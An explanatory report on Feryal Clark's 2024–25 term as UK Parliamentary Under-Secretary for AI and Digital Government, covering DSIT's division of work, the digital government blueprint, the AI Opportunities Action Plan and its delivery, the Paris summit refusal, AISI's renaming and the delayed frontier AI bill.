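# Feryal Clark as UK Minister for AI and Digital Government, 2024 to 2025

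## What was Feryal Clark's job, and what could she decide?

Feryal Clark, a Labour politician, was the UK's junior minister for AI and digital government from July 2024 to September 2025, with the formal title of Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State. She worked in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had set up in 2023 and Keir Starmer's Labour government inherited after the July 2024 election. During her time there, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, delayed a promised law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and consulted on AI and copyright. How much of this Clark could decide depended on her rank and on how DSIT divided its work.

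Clark has a degree in biomedical science and a master's in bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data, and worked for six years in NHS pathology, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Feryal Clark MP named as junior minister*. She became a councillor in the London borough of Hackney in 2006, rose to deputy mayor, and won the parliamentary seat of Enfield North in 2019. Her official GOV.UK biography, *Feryal Clark MP*, lists her opposition posts as primary care, health and crime reduction. None covered technology, whereas Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State, had shadowed the department since late 2023.

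Clark was appointed on 9 July 2024, although some accounts give 7 July. Her UK Parliament record runs from 9 July 2024 to 7 September 2025, and T-VINE's *Feryal Clark appointed junior minister at the Dept. for Science, Innovation and Technology* dates the announcement to late on Tuesday 9 July. The biography also gives 9 July but wrongly calls it a Wednesday.

### Her rank and her brief

A UK department has three ranks of minister. The Secretary of State heads the department and sits in the cabinet, Ministers of State come next, and Parliamentary Under-Secretaries of State rank lowest. The government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2024) lists Kyle as DSIT's Secretary of State, Patrick Vallance and Chris Bryant as Ministers of State, and Clark and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch as under-secretaries. An under-secretary looks after a set of subjects on the Secretary of State's behalf and can guide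 officials, meet companies and take legislation through committee. The Secretary of State answers for the department and can personally make any major decision.

Clark's responsibilities, as listed on GOV.UK's page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*, included AI regulation, AI opportunities, AI transparency and ethics, a review of large-scale compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models), cyber security, digital public services, the "digital centre of government" and digital identity. They also included the Intellectual Property Office, the Copyright Tribunal and AISI, the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. In *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP* (2024), CITMA, the trade mark attorneys' institute, judged the role substantially wider than that of her Conservative predecessor,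 Viscount Camrose.

Her colleagues' responsibilities overlapped with hers. Bryant, the *Minister of State for Data Protection and Telecoms*, had broadband, digital inclusion and the Data Bill, and was also a culture minister. Musicians or publishers worried about AI training therefore had to deal with both Clark, who was responsible for the Intellectual Property Office, and Bryant, who was responsible for the bill to which their allies in the Lords attached amendments. Jones, the *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for the Future Digital Economy and Online Safety*, had online safety, the National Data Library and "technology diffusion", which is hard to separate from Clark's "AI opportunities". Vallance, the *Minister of State for Science, Research and Innovation*, had semiconductors and the new Regulatory Innovation Office.

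The largest piece of AI policy of the period, the Action Plan, came from outside the ministerial team. In July 2024 Kyle appointed Matt Clifford, unpaid, to lead the review that became the plan. Clark's part was to tell Parliament about the appointment, which she did in a written answer on 9 September 2024, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

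### Telling her acts from Kyle's

Written answers make up much of the public record of Clark's term. A member of Parliament submits a written question to the Secretary of State, officials draft a reply, and one of the department's ministers publishes it under their own name. The question about Clifford asked what appointments "he", meaning Kyle, had made, and Clark supplied the list. Such answers are good evidence of DSIT's position on a given day, but not of what Clark thought. In July 2025, for example, she stated that AISI existed to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025), which is almost exactly the mission statement on the institute's own page.

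Kyle's decisions are easier to identify because he announced them in the first person. AISI was on Clark's list, but Kyle wrote "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" in the February 2025 statement, published by UK Parliament, that changed its name to the AI Security Institute.

A speech by Clark in the Commons does not prove that its subject was part of her job. Vallance and Jones sat in the House of Lords and could not speak in the Commons, so Kyle, Bryant and Clark had to cover for them. Online safety was Jones's responsibility, for example, but Clark replied for the government to a debate on suicide-related material online on 18 December 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Internet Service Providers and Suicide-related Content*, 2024).

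Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025) shows how ministers divided the work at oral questions on 12 February 2025. Kyle dealt with the refusal to sign in Paris and spoke of the Government Digital Service "that I launched last month". Clark took the questions on digital services for small firms and on AI growth zones, the areas set aside for data centres. She offered help and information but did not commit the government to anything new on AI. She said the government would revise its service standards to cover wider issues of inclusion, and offered to meet an MP who wanted a growth zone in Medway. When another MP raised a Chichester bookshop that could not get an internet connection, Clark referred the MP to Bryant. A questioner who said only about 15% of small businesses used AI asked her to commit to a detailed plan for getting more of them to use it. Clark pointed to the Action Plan and promised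 "more activity" in the coming months. On copyright, she gave the closing date of the consultation and said the government would then review the responses.

### The digital government half

The second half of Clark's title covered the state's own use of technology, and the main decision there was also made before she took office. On 8 July 2024, the day before her appointment, DSIT announced that it would become the digital centre of government by absorbing three Cabinet Office teams: the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK; the Central Digital and Data Office, which worked on digital policy across departments; and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector. Starmer made the move formal on 24 July in a statement in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024). When an MP asked for the timetable, Clark referred him to the Prime Minister's statement in a reply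 on 25 July, also on Parallel Parliament.

Clark had ministerial charge of the digital centre, below an interministerial group that governed digital services. Kyle told MPs in December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), that he had separated the governance of these services from their delivery. The members of the group he named were Pat McFadden for the Cabinet Office, Darren Jones for the Treasury and himself. Clark's remit grew in June 2025, when Starmer moved responsibility for public sector cyber security from the Cabinet Office to GDS, as reported in techUK's *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security*.

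The case for the reorganisation rested on a review that Kyle presented to Parliament on 21 January 2025. The public sector spent over £26 billion a year on digital technology and employed nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals, according to DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025). Kyle's accompanying statement, UK Parliament's *The State of Digital Government and Blueprint for Modern Digital Government* (2025), picked out the failures:

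- 47% of central government services still relied on phone calls, paper forms or other non-digital methods, and the vehicle licensing agency alone processed 45,000 letters a day.
- More than half of the government's technology budget went to consultants, contractors and outside suppliers.
- A person managing a long-term disability had to deal with more than 40 services across nine organisations.
- Satisfaction with government digital services had fallen by 11% in a decade.
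- Failure to adopt new technology cost the taxpayer £45 billion a year.

DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence* shows satisfaction falling from 79% to 68%, a drop of 11 percentage points, or about 14% of the starting level. The same evidence estimates that better technology might bring the public sector a further £45 billion to £87 billion in savings and productivity gains, so the £45 billion is the low end of a range. That £45 billion is much larger than the whole annual digital budget, so most of it would have to come from staff time and the way services work, which DSIT did not control.

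The same day, Kyle published DSIT's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025), a six-point plan to fix these problems: join up public services, use AI for the public good, build shared infrastructure such as the GOV.UK One Login account, raise the standing and pay of digital specialists, reform funding and procurement, and publish performance data. An enlarged GDS would carry out the plan. It would combine the three teams from the Cabinet Office with the Geospatial Commission and part of DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

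AI tools for officials were the most visible part of the programme. Kyle announced a set nicknamed Humphrey, which The Register's *UK tech minister booted out in weekend cabinet reshuffle* lists among his acts in office. Clark reported results for a different product, Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In June 2025 she told an MP, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), that 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments had tried it and could save an average of 26 minutes a day, or about two weeks a year. She did not address whether this would reduce costs, which happens only if a department uses the time saved to do more work or employs fewer people.

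Clark contributed to the argument in a letter of 3 March 2025 to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, which had opened an inquiry into the digital centre. In extracts published in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under Secretary of State* (2025), Clark wrote, "The current paradigm of digital transformation is not working". The letter she signed used the department's language. Kyle had used nearly the same words in January, down to the shortage of skilled people "to sustain and transform" the technology, and her line about being "a long way from building a truly digital state" also appears in DSIT's written evidence.

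Outsiders mostly accepted the review's account of the problems but doubted that the plan would fix them. In *Interview with Feryal Clark, Minister for AI and Digital Government*, UKAuthority, a trade publication on public sector technology, asked Clark what was different now after so many attempts to join up services. Its analysis, *Delving into the digital government blueprint*, called the plan "very familiar" and criticised DSIT for not tying its remedies to the root causes in the review.

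Funding was one of those causes. In March 2025, a Treasury team reported in the *Performance Review of Digital Spend* that funding processes were too complex for many digital projects and delayed decisions. DSIT conceded in its evidence to the committee that only one in five people surveyed for the review thought the funding model allowed effective investment. It said the digital centre would work with the Treasury on reform. Clark could press for this, but the Treasury controlled the funding.

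The blueprint promised to bring digital leaders into the centre of decision-making, and ministers indicated that they would recruit a permanent government chief digital officer by open competition. They later dropped the post. Civil Service World's *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role* reports that Ian Murray, who took over digital government after Clark, confirmed to the Public Accounts Committee that DSIT's permanent secretary would keep the oversight instead. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* (2026), Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, wrote that DSIT had at first struggled to exert influence across government and that the transfer of digital teams had caused trouble with senior recruitment, but that the department had begun to establish itself.

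By the end of December 2025, people had downloaded the GOV.UK app 316,000 times, according to the Government Digital Service's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026), and it was still a test version. The GOV.UK Wallet held one credential, a digital card for military veterans. This was modest progress after a year, though a fair number of the blueprint's promises were about hiring, funding and old systems, and a year is a short time to change those.

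### The reshuffle and the later history of the post

Starmer reshuffled his government in September 2025 after Angela Rayner resigned as deputy prime minister. The official list, *Ministerial appointments* (2025), includes Clark and Jones among those who left the government but gives no reasons. Kyle and Bryant moved to the Department for Business and Trade, and Liz Kendall became Secretary of State at DSIT. Only Vallance stayed at DSIT, and he took on a second job at the energy department. Clark remained MP for Enfield North.

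Three ministers took over parts of Clark's brief. Kanishka Narayan, an MP since 2024, became *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)* on 7 September and took AI opportunities, AISI and the Intellectual Property Office. Murray, a Minister of State and so a rank above Clark, took digital products and digital identity, according to his biography, *The Rt Hon Ian Murray MP*. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Economy)*, took cyber security. None of their lists of responsibilities includes "AI regulation", which had been on Clark's.

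The arrangement lasted ten months. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. His *Machinery of Government changes* moved AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, and GDS to an enlarged culture department. On 20 July Narayan was promoted to Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, a post shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), he has the right to attend cabinet, which Clark never had. Dunlop pointed out that GDS is in neither of his departments.

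## What did the AI Opportunities Action Plan promise, and what was delivered?

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and investor, wrote the Action Plan for Peter Kyle. It made 50 recommendations on using AI to raise growth and improve public services. The government endorsed it in January 2025, and a year later counted 38 of the 50 as met. By then the government had switched on one large new supercomputer and named five areas for data centres, but most of the computing capacity Clifford called for did not yet exist.

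Kyle announced the commission on 26 July 2024, in DSIT's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, and set up an AI Opportunities Unit in the department to carry out the proposals. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan terms of reference*, DSIT asked Clifford how the UK could build a globally competitive AI industry, use AI to raise productivity and serve citizens better, and improve the data, infrastructure, procurement and regulation needed for all three. Clifford reported to Kyle. Kyle promised to address the risks of the most powerful models separately, through legislation.

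The government published the plan and its response together on 13 January 2025. In the Commons debate on Kyle's statement (2025), the Conservative spokesman Alan Mak complained that the plan had been ready in September and due out in November. Kyle did not address the delay in his reply.

### What Clifford recommended

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) devoted 30 of its 50 recommendations to foundations: compute, data, skills and regulation. The most measurable was to expand the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded pool of supercomputers for academics and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford expected publicly controlled machines to meet only a small fraction of the country's computing needs and private data centres to meet much of the rest. He proposed AI Growth Zones, with faster planning approval and access to power, to attract those data centres. He also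 asked the government to pick at least five valuable public datasets and open them to AI researchers through a new National Data Library.

Another 19 recommendations aimed to get people to use AI, especially in public services. Clifford's method was "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials would track what AI could do and match it to their problems, test cheap prototypes quickly, and then use central funding to spread the ones that worked. He thought the public sector already had good examples, but that they stayed small and isolated. He therefore wanted buying rules to be light for small trials and stricter as the sums grew.

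The last recommendation was to create a unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in AI companies and help them with computing, data and recruitment. Clifford argued that the leading firms were too far ahead for the market alone to fund a British challenger, and that a country without a stake in such firms would have little say over the technology.

Clifford called the programme an "asymmetric bet". If AI progress slowed, the country would still benefit from today's tools and better infrastructure, whereas if progress continued, the country would lose a great deal if it had stood aside. The argument is weakest on how long the infrastructure would keep its value. Clifford assumed that by 2030 a pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing, which is a reason not to buy too much early.

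### Did the government accept all 50?

Kyle told MPs that the government was "accepting all 50 recommendations", and Clark repeated the claim in written answers that June and July. However, the table in DSIT's official response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), lists 47 recommendations as "Agree", two as "Partially agree" and one with no verdict.

The government partially accepted two recommendations. One was for a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, where DSIT promised only to discuss what role government might play. The other was for a review of visas for graduates of top AI universities, where DSIT pointed to existing visa routes. The government gave no verdict on one recommendation, to reform the rules on text and data mining, on which it had opened a consultation.

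For some of the 47 recommendations marked as agreed, DSIT also committed to less than Clifford had proposed. He wanted the government to require all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI innovation. DSIT agreed, but said it would "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activity. He wanted AI specialists in government to be paid at least 75% of the private-sector rate, and DSIT agreed to build on existing recruitment work without mentioning pay. It said it would "explore" how to take forward six of the seven data recommendations.

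### The computing promise

A week after commissioning Clifford, the government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, these were £500 million for the AI Research Resource and an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which had already spent £31 million on housing it. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that the government kept a separate £300 million for the Resource because the money was already in place.

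Kyle denied that this was a cut. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) quotes him telling a Lords committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", since the Treasury had never allocated money for it. To keep it, DSIT would have had to take the money from elsewhere in its budget or persuade the Treasury to provide it. The Conservatives answered that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. One year's underspend would not have secured a project of this length, so Kyle had the stronger argument about the budget. But Edinburgh had relied on a government announcement when it planned and built for the project.

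In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, close to the sum it had dropped ten months earlier. The delay still left researchers facing a gap in service. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in 2026 that the existing Edinburgh machine, Archer2, would close 13 months before its replacement could start, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK falls behind on supercomputing amid slow investment, NAO warns*. UK Research and Innovation, the body in charge, believed it could limit the disruption.

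Edinburgh's machine is for general scientific work. Clifford left that kind of computing out of his review, noting only that the case for it was well established. His twentyfold target applied to the AI Research Resource, whose capacity is measured in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations with decimal numbers per second. AI figures usually count lower-precision calculations than those traditionally used to rate scientific supercomputers, so the two kinds of exaflop are not comparable.

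DSIT's January 2026 infographic, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists computing capacity of 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. Capacity has risen 10.5 times and is now 5% of the target. Reaching the target would take growth of about 80% a year for five years. DSIT measures the promised twentyfold increase from 2025. If it had measured from 2024, the target would be 40 exaflops, and more than half of that would already exist.

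Most of the increase to 21 exaflops came from Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol that opened in July 2025. Labour deserves credit for finishing it, but the Conservatives had started the Research Resource. Labour's own next steps are a sixfold expansion of the Cambridge site, which DSIT planned for spring 2026, and up to £250 million for cloud computing. DSIT's long-term strategy, the *UK Compute Roadmap*, promises up to £2 billion to support them. The department had promised the strategy for spring 2025 and published it that July.

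Even 420 exaflops may look modest by 2030. Clifford assumed that the computing needed for AI work would keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow twentyfold in a little over two years.

### Clark's part

On launch day, while Kyle presented the plan to the Commons, Clark toured Dawn, the Cambridge supercomputer in the AI Research Resource, according to the University of Cambridge's *Minister for AI and Digital Government visits Cambridge* (2025). After that, her role in the plan was mostly to answer questions about it in Parliament, including in four written answers titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

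On 12 February, Clark replied to two questions from an MP, who had asked whether DSIT requested changes to Clifford's report and whether it edited the report before publication. She called the report independent and said that Clifford "regularly updated ministers on progress" before submitting the final version, but she did not answer yes or no to either question. Ministers clearly knew what to expect, which is normal for a commissioned review and explains how they could respond to 50 recommendations on the day of publication. Her reply leaves open whether they influenced the content.

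On 12 June Clark listed the progress so far: a first meeting of the AI Energy Council, a memorandum of understanding with the AI company Anthropic, and the opening of applications for Growth Zones. The Energy Council brings together energy and technology firms under Kyle and the Energy Secretary. A memorandum of understanding sets out what two parties intend to do together, normally without legal force. By 17 July the Energy Council had met twice, and Clark added the £2 billion for AI up to 2029–30 from that summer's Spending Review. The rest of the list was unchanged. Mak had criticised the plan at its launch for having no new funding, and the £2 billion was the first substantial answer to him.

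Clark's computing figures were confusing. In June she expected Isambard-AI and Dawn to increase the UK's AI capacity twentyfold. Hansard's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* records a minister in the Lords saying "thirtyfold" a week earlier, and DSIT's later numbers imply about tenfold. In July Clark used "twentyfold" for a different increase, the future expansion of the Research Resource. The department may have been using different starting points, but readers of the written answers could easily have thought that the 2030 target was about to be met in 2025.

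Her last contribution was a letter on AI literacy, dated 28 August 2025, ten days before she left office. She was replying to Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say in how data is used. He had written on behalf of 70 academics, campaigners and community members to ask for critical AI education for all citizens. Clark (2025) apologised for taking seven weeks to reply and agreed that being ready for AI "requires more than technical training". The programmes she cited were mainly for people studying or working in the field, such as conversion courses and the Spärck scholarships for master's students. She announced no new money or policy, but said DSIT was exploring how to expand independent learning, and passed the request for a meeting to officials.

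### Growth Zones

The first zone was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, with a data centre starting at 100 megawatts and growing to 500. By January 2026 there were four more, in the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. Narayan (2026), in *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan*, told Parliament that the Lanarkshire site would bring £8.2 billion of private investment and more than 3,400 jobs.

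These are forecasts, and the government described them carelessly. Narayan said the five zones were "expected to support up to 15,000 jobs". DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), published the same day, describes them as "creating more than 15,000 jobs" and generating £28.2 billion of investment. Earlier that month, City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) found that only one of the four zones then announced had begun preparing the ground. Developers were commonly waiting eight to ten years for a grid connection, the problem the zones are meant to solve.

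AI Growth Zones had made some progress by the second half of 2026. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* notes a £300 million financing package in Lanarkshire and a first commercial customer commitment in South Wales, but describes delivery as uneven and the evidence of local benefit as thin. Data centres need few staff once they are running. For example, a proposed £10 billion campus in Northumberland would have 400 permanent full-time jobs on site. When asked to split its jobs forecast between construction, permanent and indirect work, the government said it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs would be or where.

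### What 38 out of 50 means

DSIT said in January 2026 that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". By that wording, an action counts if the government did what it had committed to do, which in many cases was less than Clifford had asked for. The action does not have to show results. *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), by the technology trade body techUK, found the most progress in planning compute, designating zones, running skills programmes and founding institutions such as the Sovereign AI Unit. Work still under way included spreading successful pilots nationally, building AI into everyday public services, helping small firms and settling regulation.

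The law firm Lewis Silkin calculated that the government had met only half of the plan's recommendations on regulation, and found no progress on text and data mining. A proposed "AI Growth Lab", in which firms could try out products that current rules hold back, had not moved beyond a call for evidence.

"Scan, Pilot, Scale" had led to several pilots but limited scaling. Minute, a tool that writes up meetings, was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 councils. Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, was due to reach all councils by spring 2026. The government's best figure was that AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. That is a real result, but the fund behind it predated the plan, and Clifford had cited it as an example of what already worked.

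Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, argued more broadly in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that the government's online dashboard counts money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, when what matters is faster economic growth. Li saw many trials of AI but few firms reorganising around it, and attributed this more to unclear liability and regulation than to a shortage of skills. If Li is right, the million training courses the government reported will do less than it hopes.

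The government defended the programme by saying it was already having practical effects. Besides the X-rays, it pointed to the £6 billion that UK AI firms raised in 2025, up from £3.3 billion the year before. It did not estimate how much of this would have been raised without the programme, in a year when investors were investing heavily in AI worldwide. It also accepted that much remained to be done, and listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" among the next steps. Li's criticism does not show that the plan has failed, because a year is too short to expect a change in national growth, but it does show that the count of 38 out of 50 is little evidence of whether the plan is working.

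Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, lowered expectations on one point. Starmer had launched the plan with talk of an "AI superpower", but Kendall said that the UK "shouldn’t try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, as quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

The Sovereign AI unit has since moved fastest. techUK reported that the unit, which has up to £500 million in funding, had taken stakes in three companies and signed computing agreements with six more by mid-2026, but thought it too soon to judge the wider effect on the sector. In October the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced a further £60 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

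### Clifford's outside interests

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs new technology companies, and several of his recommendations would help such companies and their investors. *Revealed*, an investigation by Democracy for Sale, a news site that covers money in politics, found that he had interests in almost 500 technology firms. An industry source told the site that the government should not have given one such investor the job of writing the policy and then accepted everything on the day of publication. Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?* quotes a similar complaint from Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, about listening only to those who stand to gain.

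On 21 January 2025, Clark replied for the government in *Matt Clifford* (2025) that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed safeguards with DSIT's top official, all published on GOV.UK. The update log of DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) records that Clifford had sold his shares in the AI company Faculty by late February.

However, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that the published list left out Clifford's role at an AI investment fund run by the advisory firm Hakluyt, and other AI interests held through Entrepreneur First. The site understood that Clifford had told DSIT about them but that the department had not put them in the public register. If so, the fault was mainly DSIT's, and Clark's assurance to MPs suggested more openness than the register justified. Clifford said he believed that the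 department's safeguards managed any conflict. DSIT did not answer the site's questions.

Clifford stepped down as Starmer's AI adviser in June 2025 for personal reasons, according to Nugent's *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI* (2025). In 2026 he took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, the public agency that funds high-risk research. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford then resigned from ARIA, and the committee wrote again to ask why the government had reportedly been willing to let him do both jobs (UK Parliament, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*).

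## Why did the promised law on frontier AI not appear?

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not passed such a law. Ministers said at various times that they were still drafting it, that they wanted a wider bill, and that existing regulators could handle most AI. Anonymous Labour sources said instead that ministers did not want to upset the new Trump administration. That explanation fits the timing of the main delay better.

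### What Labour promised

The government included the manifesto commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, on 17 July 2024. Nine days later, Kyle outlined the law to Parliament in the written statement that announced Clifford's review. The law would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models and would create no new rules for people using AI. It would also give AISI a legal basis and a permanent remit. Kyle argued that this would help growth by ending uncertainty for developers, and said a consultation would follow "shortly".

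Establishing AISI in law would have made it harder to abolish. Ministers had set it up without an act of Parliament, so they could rename, move or close it on their own authority. But legal status alone would not have let AISI demand anything from companies. It tested models with developers' permission, and the government relied on voluntary commitments that companies had made around the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

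Press reports described a short bill that would have changed this. According to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*, the bill had been due before Christmas 2024 and would have required companies to submit large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to AISI for testing. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, it was meant to ease fears that AI could endanger humanity or help people with bad intentions.

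### What Clark told Parliament

Clark answered written questions about the law throughout her first year, and her wording varied. On 25 July 2024 she promised "targeted requirements on a handful of companies" and a public consultation before any legislation. On 19 November, in reply to a question about AI assurance (checking that AI systems meet standards), she called them "binding requirements" and presented them as adding to the work of existing regulators. On 15 January 2025 she again promised "new, binding requirements" and said the law would put AISI on a permanent footing.

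Clark's answer of 3 February began with the principle that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", so a financial regulator, for example, deals with AI in banks. She then said the government was developing "highly targeted" proposals for the most powerful systems, but her answer did not include the word "binding".

The absence of the word "binding" is weak evidence that the policy had changed, even though reports of a delay appeared later that month. Clark had not used the word in July 2024 either, and "highly targeted" was Kyle's own phrase from that summer. Officials also draft these replies to fit the question, and the MP had asked about ethical practices, protection for workers and the accountability of AI companies in general.

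Her answers in July 2025 are more informative, because MPs had begun to ask about specific parts of the law. When one asked for the timetable of the consultation, Clark replied on 7 July that the government planned to publish it "later this year", almost twelve months after Kyle had said "shortly".

Another MP asked whether the government would require companies to have their models tested before release, which was the main duty in the reported bill. Clark replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to deliver the manifesto commitment, a firmer promise than February's. She described AISI's testing work but did not say whether testing would become compulsory.

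When asked on 18 July whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied in *AI Security Institute* with a paragraph about economic opportunity and regulation at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. So the government was still promising a law two months before Clark left office, but she would not tell MPs whether it would contain a testing duty or any powers for AISI.

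### The refusal to sign in Paris

The government's attitude to AI regulation had come under scrutiny in February, when France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit's Leaders' Declaration set out shared principles and called for AI to be sustainable. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* described it as a pact on "open, inclusive and ethical AI".

On 11 February, 58 countries, including China, signed the AI summit declaration, as did the EU and the African Union (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, perhaps because it included the two unions in that total as well as listing them separately. The UK and the United States did not sign.

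Downing Street explained the decision that afternoon, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A spokesman said the declaration did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. He denied that the UK was following the Americans, saying "This isn't about the US."

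Clark's comment that day was vaguer. Figueiredo and Hersey quoted her as saying that "there were areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". It is unclear whether she attended the summit.

On 7 March Clark gave a fuller account to an MP who had asked about the effect on Britain's reputation. She said the UK agreed with much of the declaration and had worked for text that balanced opportunity with security, but that the negotiators could not agree on every part. She added that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cyber security and the effect of AI on the workforce.

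These explanations are compatible, although Clark never identified the passages in dispute. Vallance had been more specific on 26 February, when he repeated Downing Street's two complaints in the Lords. Clark's list of other agreements supports the government's account. LBC noted reports that the Americans disliked the declaration's wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". The British government probably did not share that objection, since it signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit.

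Law Gazette concluded that the UK and the US had refused for apparently opposite reasons. The UK said the text was too vague, while the US Vice President, JD Vance, warned in his summit speech against an overly cautious approach to regulation.

Still, the official reasons are not wholly convincing. Even if the declaration said too little about security, the UK could easily have signed it and asked for more. Figueiredo and Hersey mentioned speculation that Britain had sided with the United States to encourage further engagement. No public statement by ministers confirms this, but the decision did spare them a disagreement with Washington.

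### AISI's new name

Three days after the summit, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would prioritise serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

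Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, agreed, saying it had focused on security from the start. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that other DSIT programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge competition, were dealing with bias. He had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that future dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

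Critics saw a larger change. Computing wrote that AISI would drop bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" in favour of cyber security and crime. It took the new name and the refusal in Paris as signs that Britain would follow America in preferring innovation with little regulation. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, pointed to AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and argued that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.

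Computing overstated the change in AISI's work. In his letter, Kyle kept the risk of models acting without human direction within AISI's remit, and AISI was still testing the most advanced models in October 2026. The AI Now Institute was right about the emphasis on national security, but the government described the defence partnership as a way to assess risks, and Kyle described the partnership as continuing.

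More importantly for the promised law, the Munich press release also left out the plan to give the institute a permanent remit through legislation, which Kyle had told Parliament about in July 2024. He did not mention it in his letter to Onwurah either.

### Why ministers delayed

Later that month, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers planned to hold the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*. City AM reported that there were three sources and that ministers were reluctant to discourage investment, particularly from American technology firms. Computing reported that fear of a backlash from Washington had repeatedly delayed the bill. These accounts appear to rest on the same Guardian story, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

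The timing supports the sources' account. Clark was still promising "binding requirements" five days before Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and within about five weeks the bill had been delayed by at least several months. Most leading developers were American, so a British testing requirement would have applied mainly to American companies just as Vance was telling Europe to regulate less.

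But American pressure cannot explain the whole delay. In July 2024 Kyle promised the consultation would come "shortly", and it had not appeared when Trump won the election that November. Ministers did not say why the bill was already late.

By June 2025 Kyle planned to replace the short bill with a more extensive one covering both safety and copyright, and to introduce it in the next parliamentary session, according to Tech Monitor, which cited the Guardian. In July Lewis Silkin (2025) expected that session to begin in May 2026 and told readers not to expect any UK AI legislation soon.

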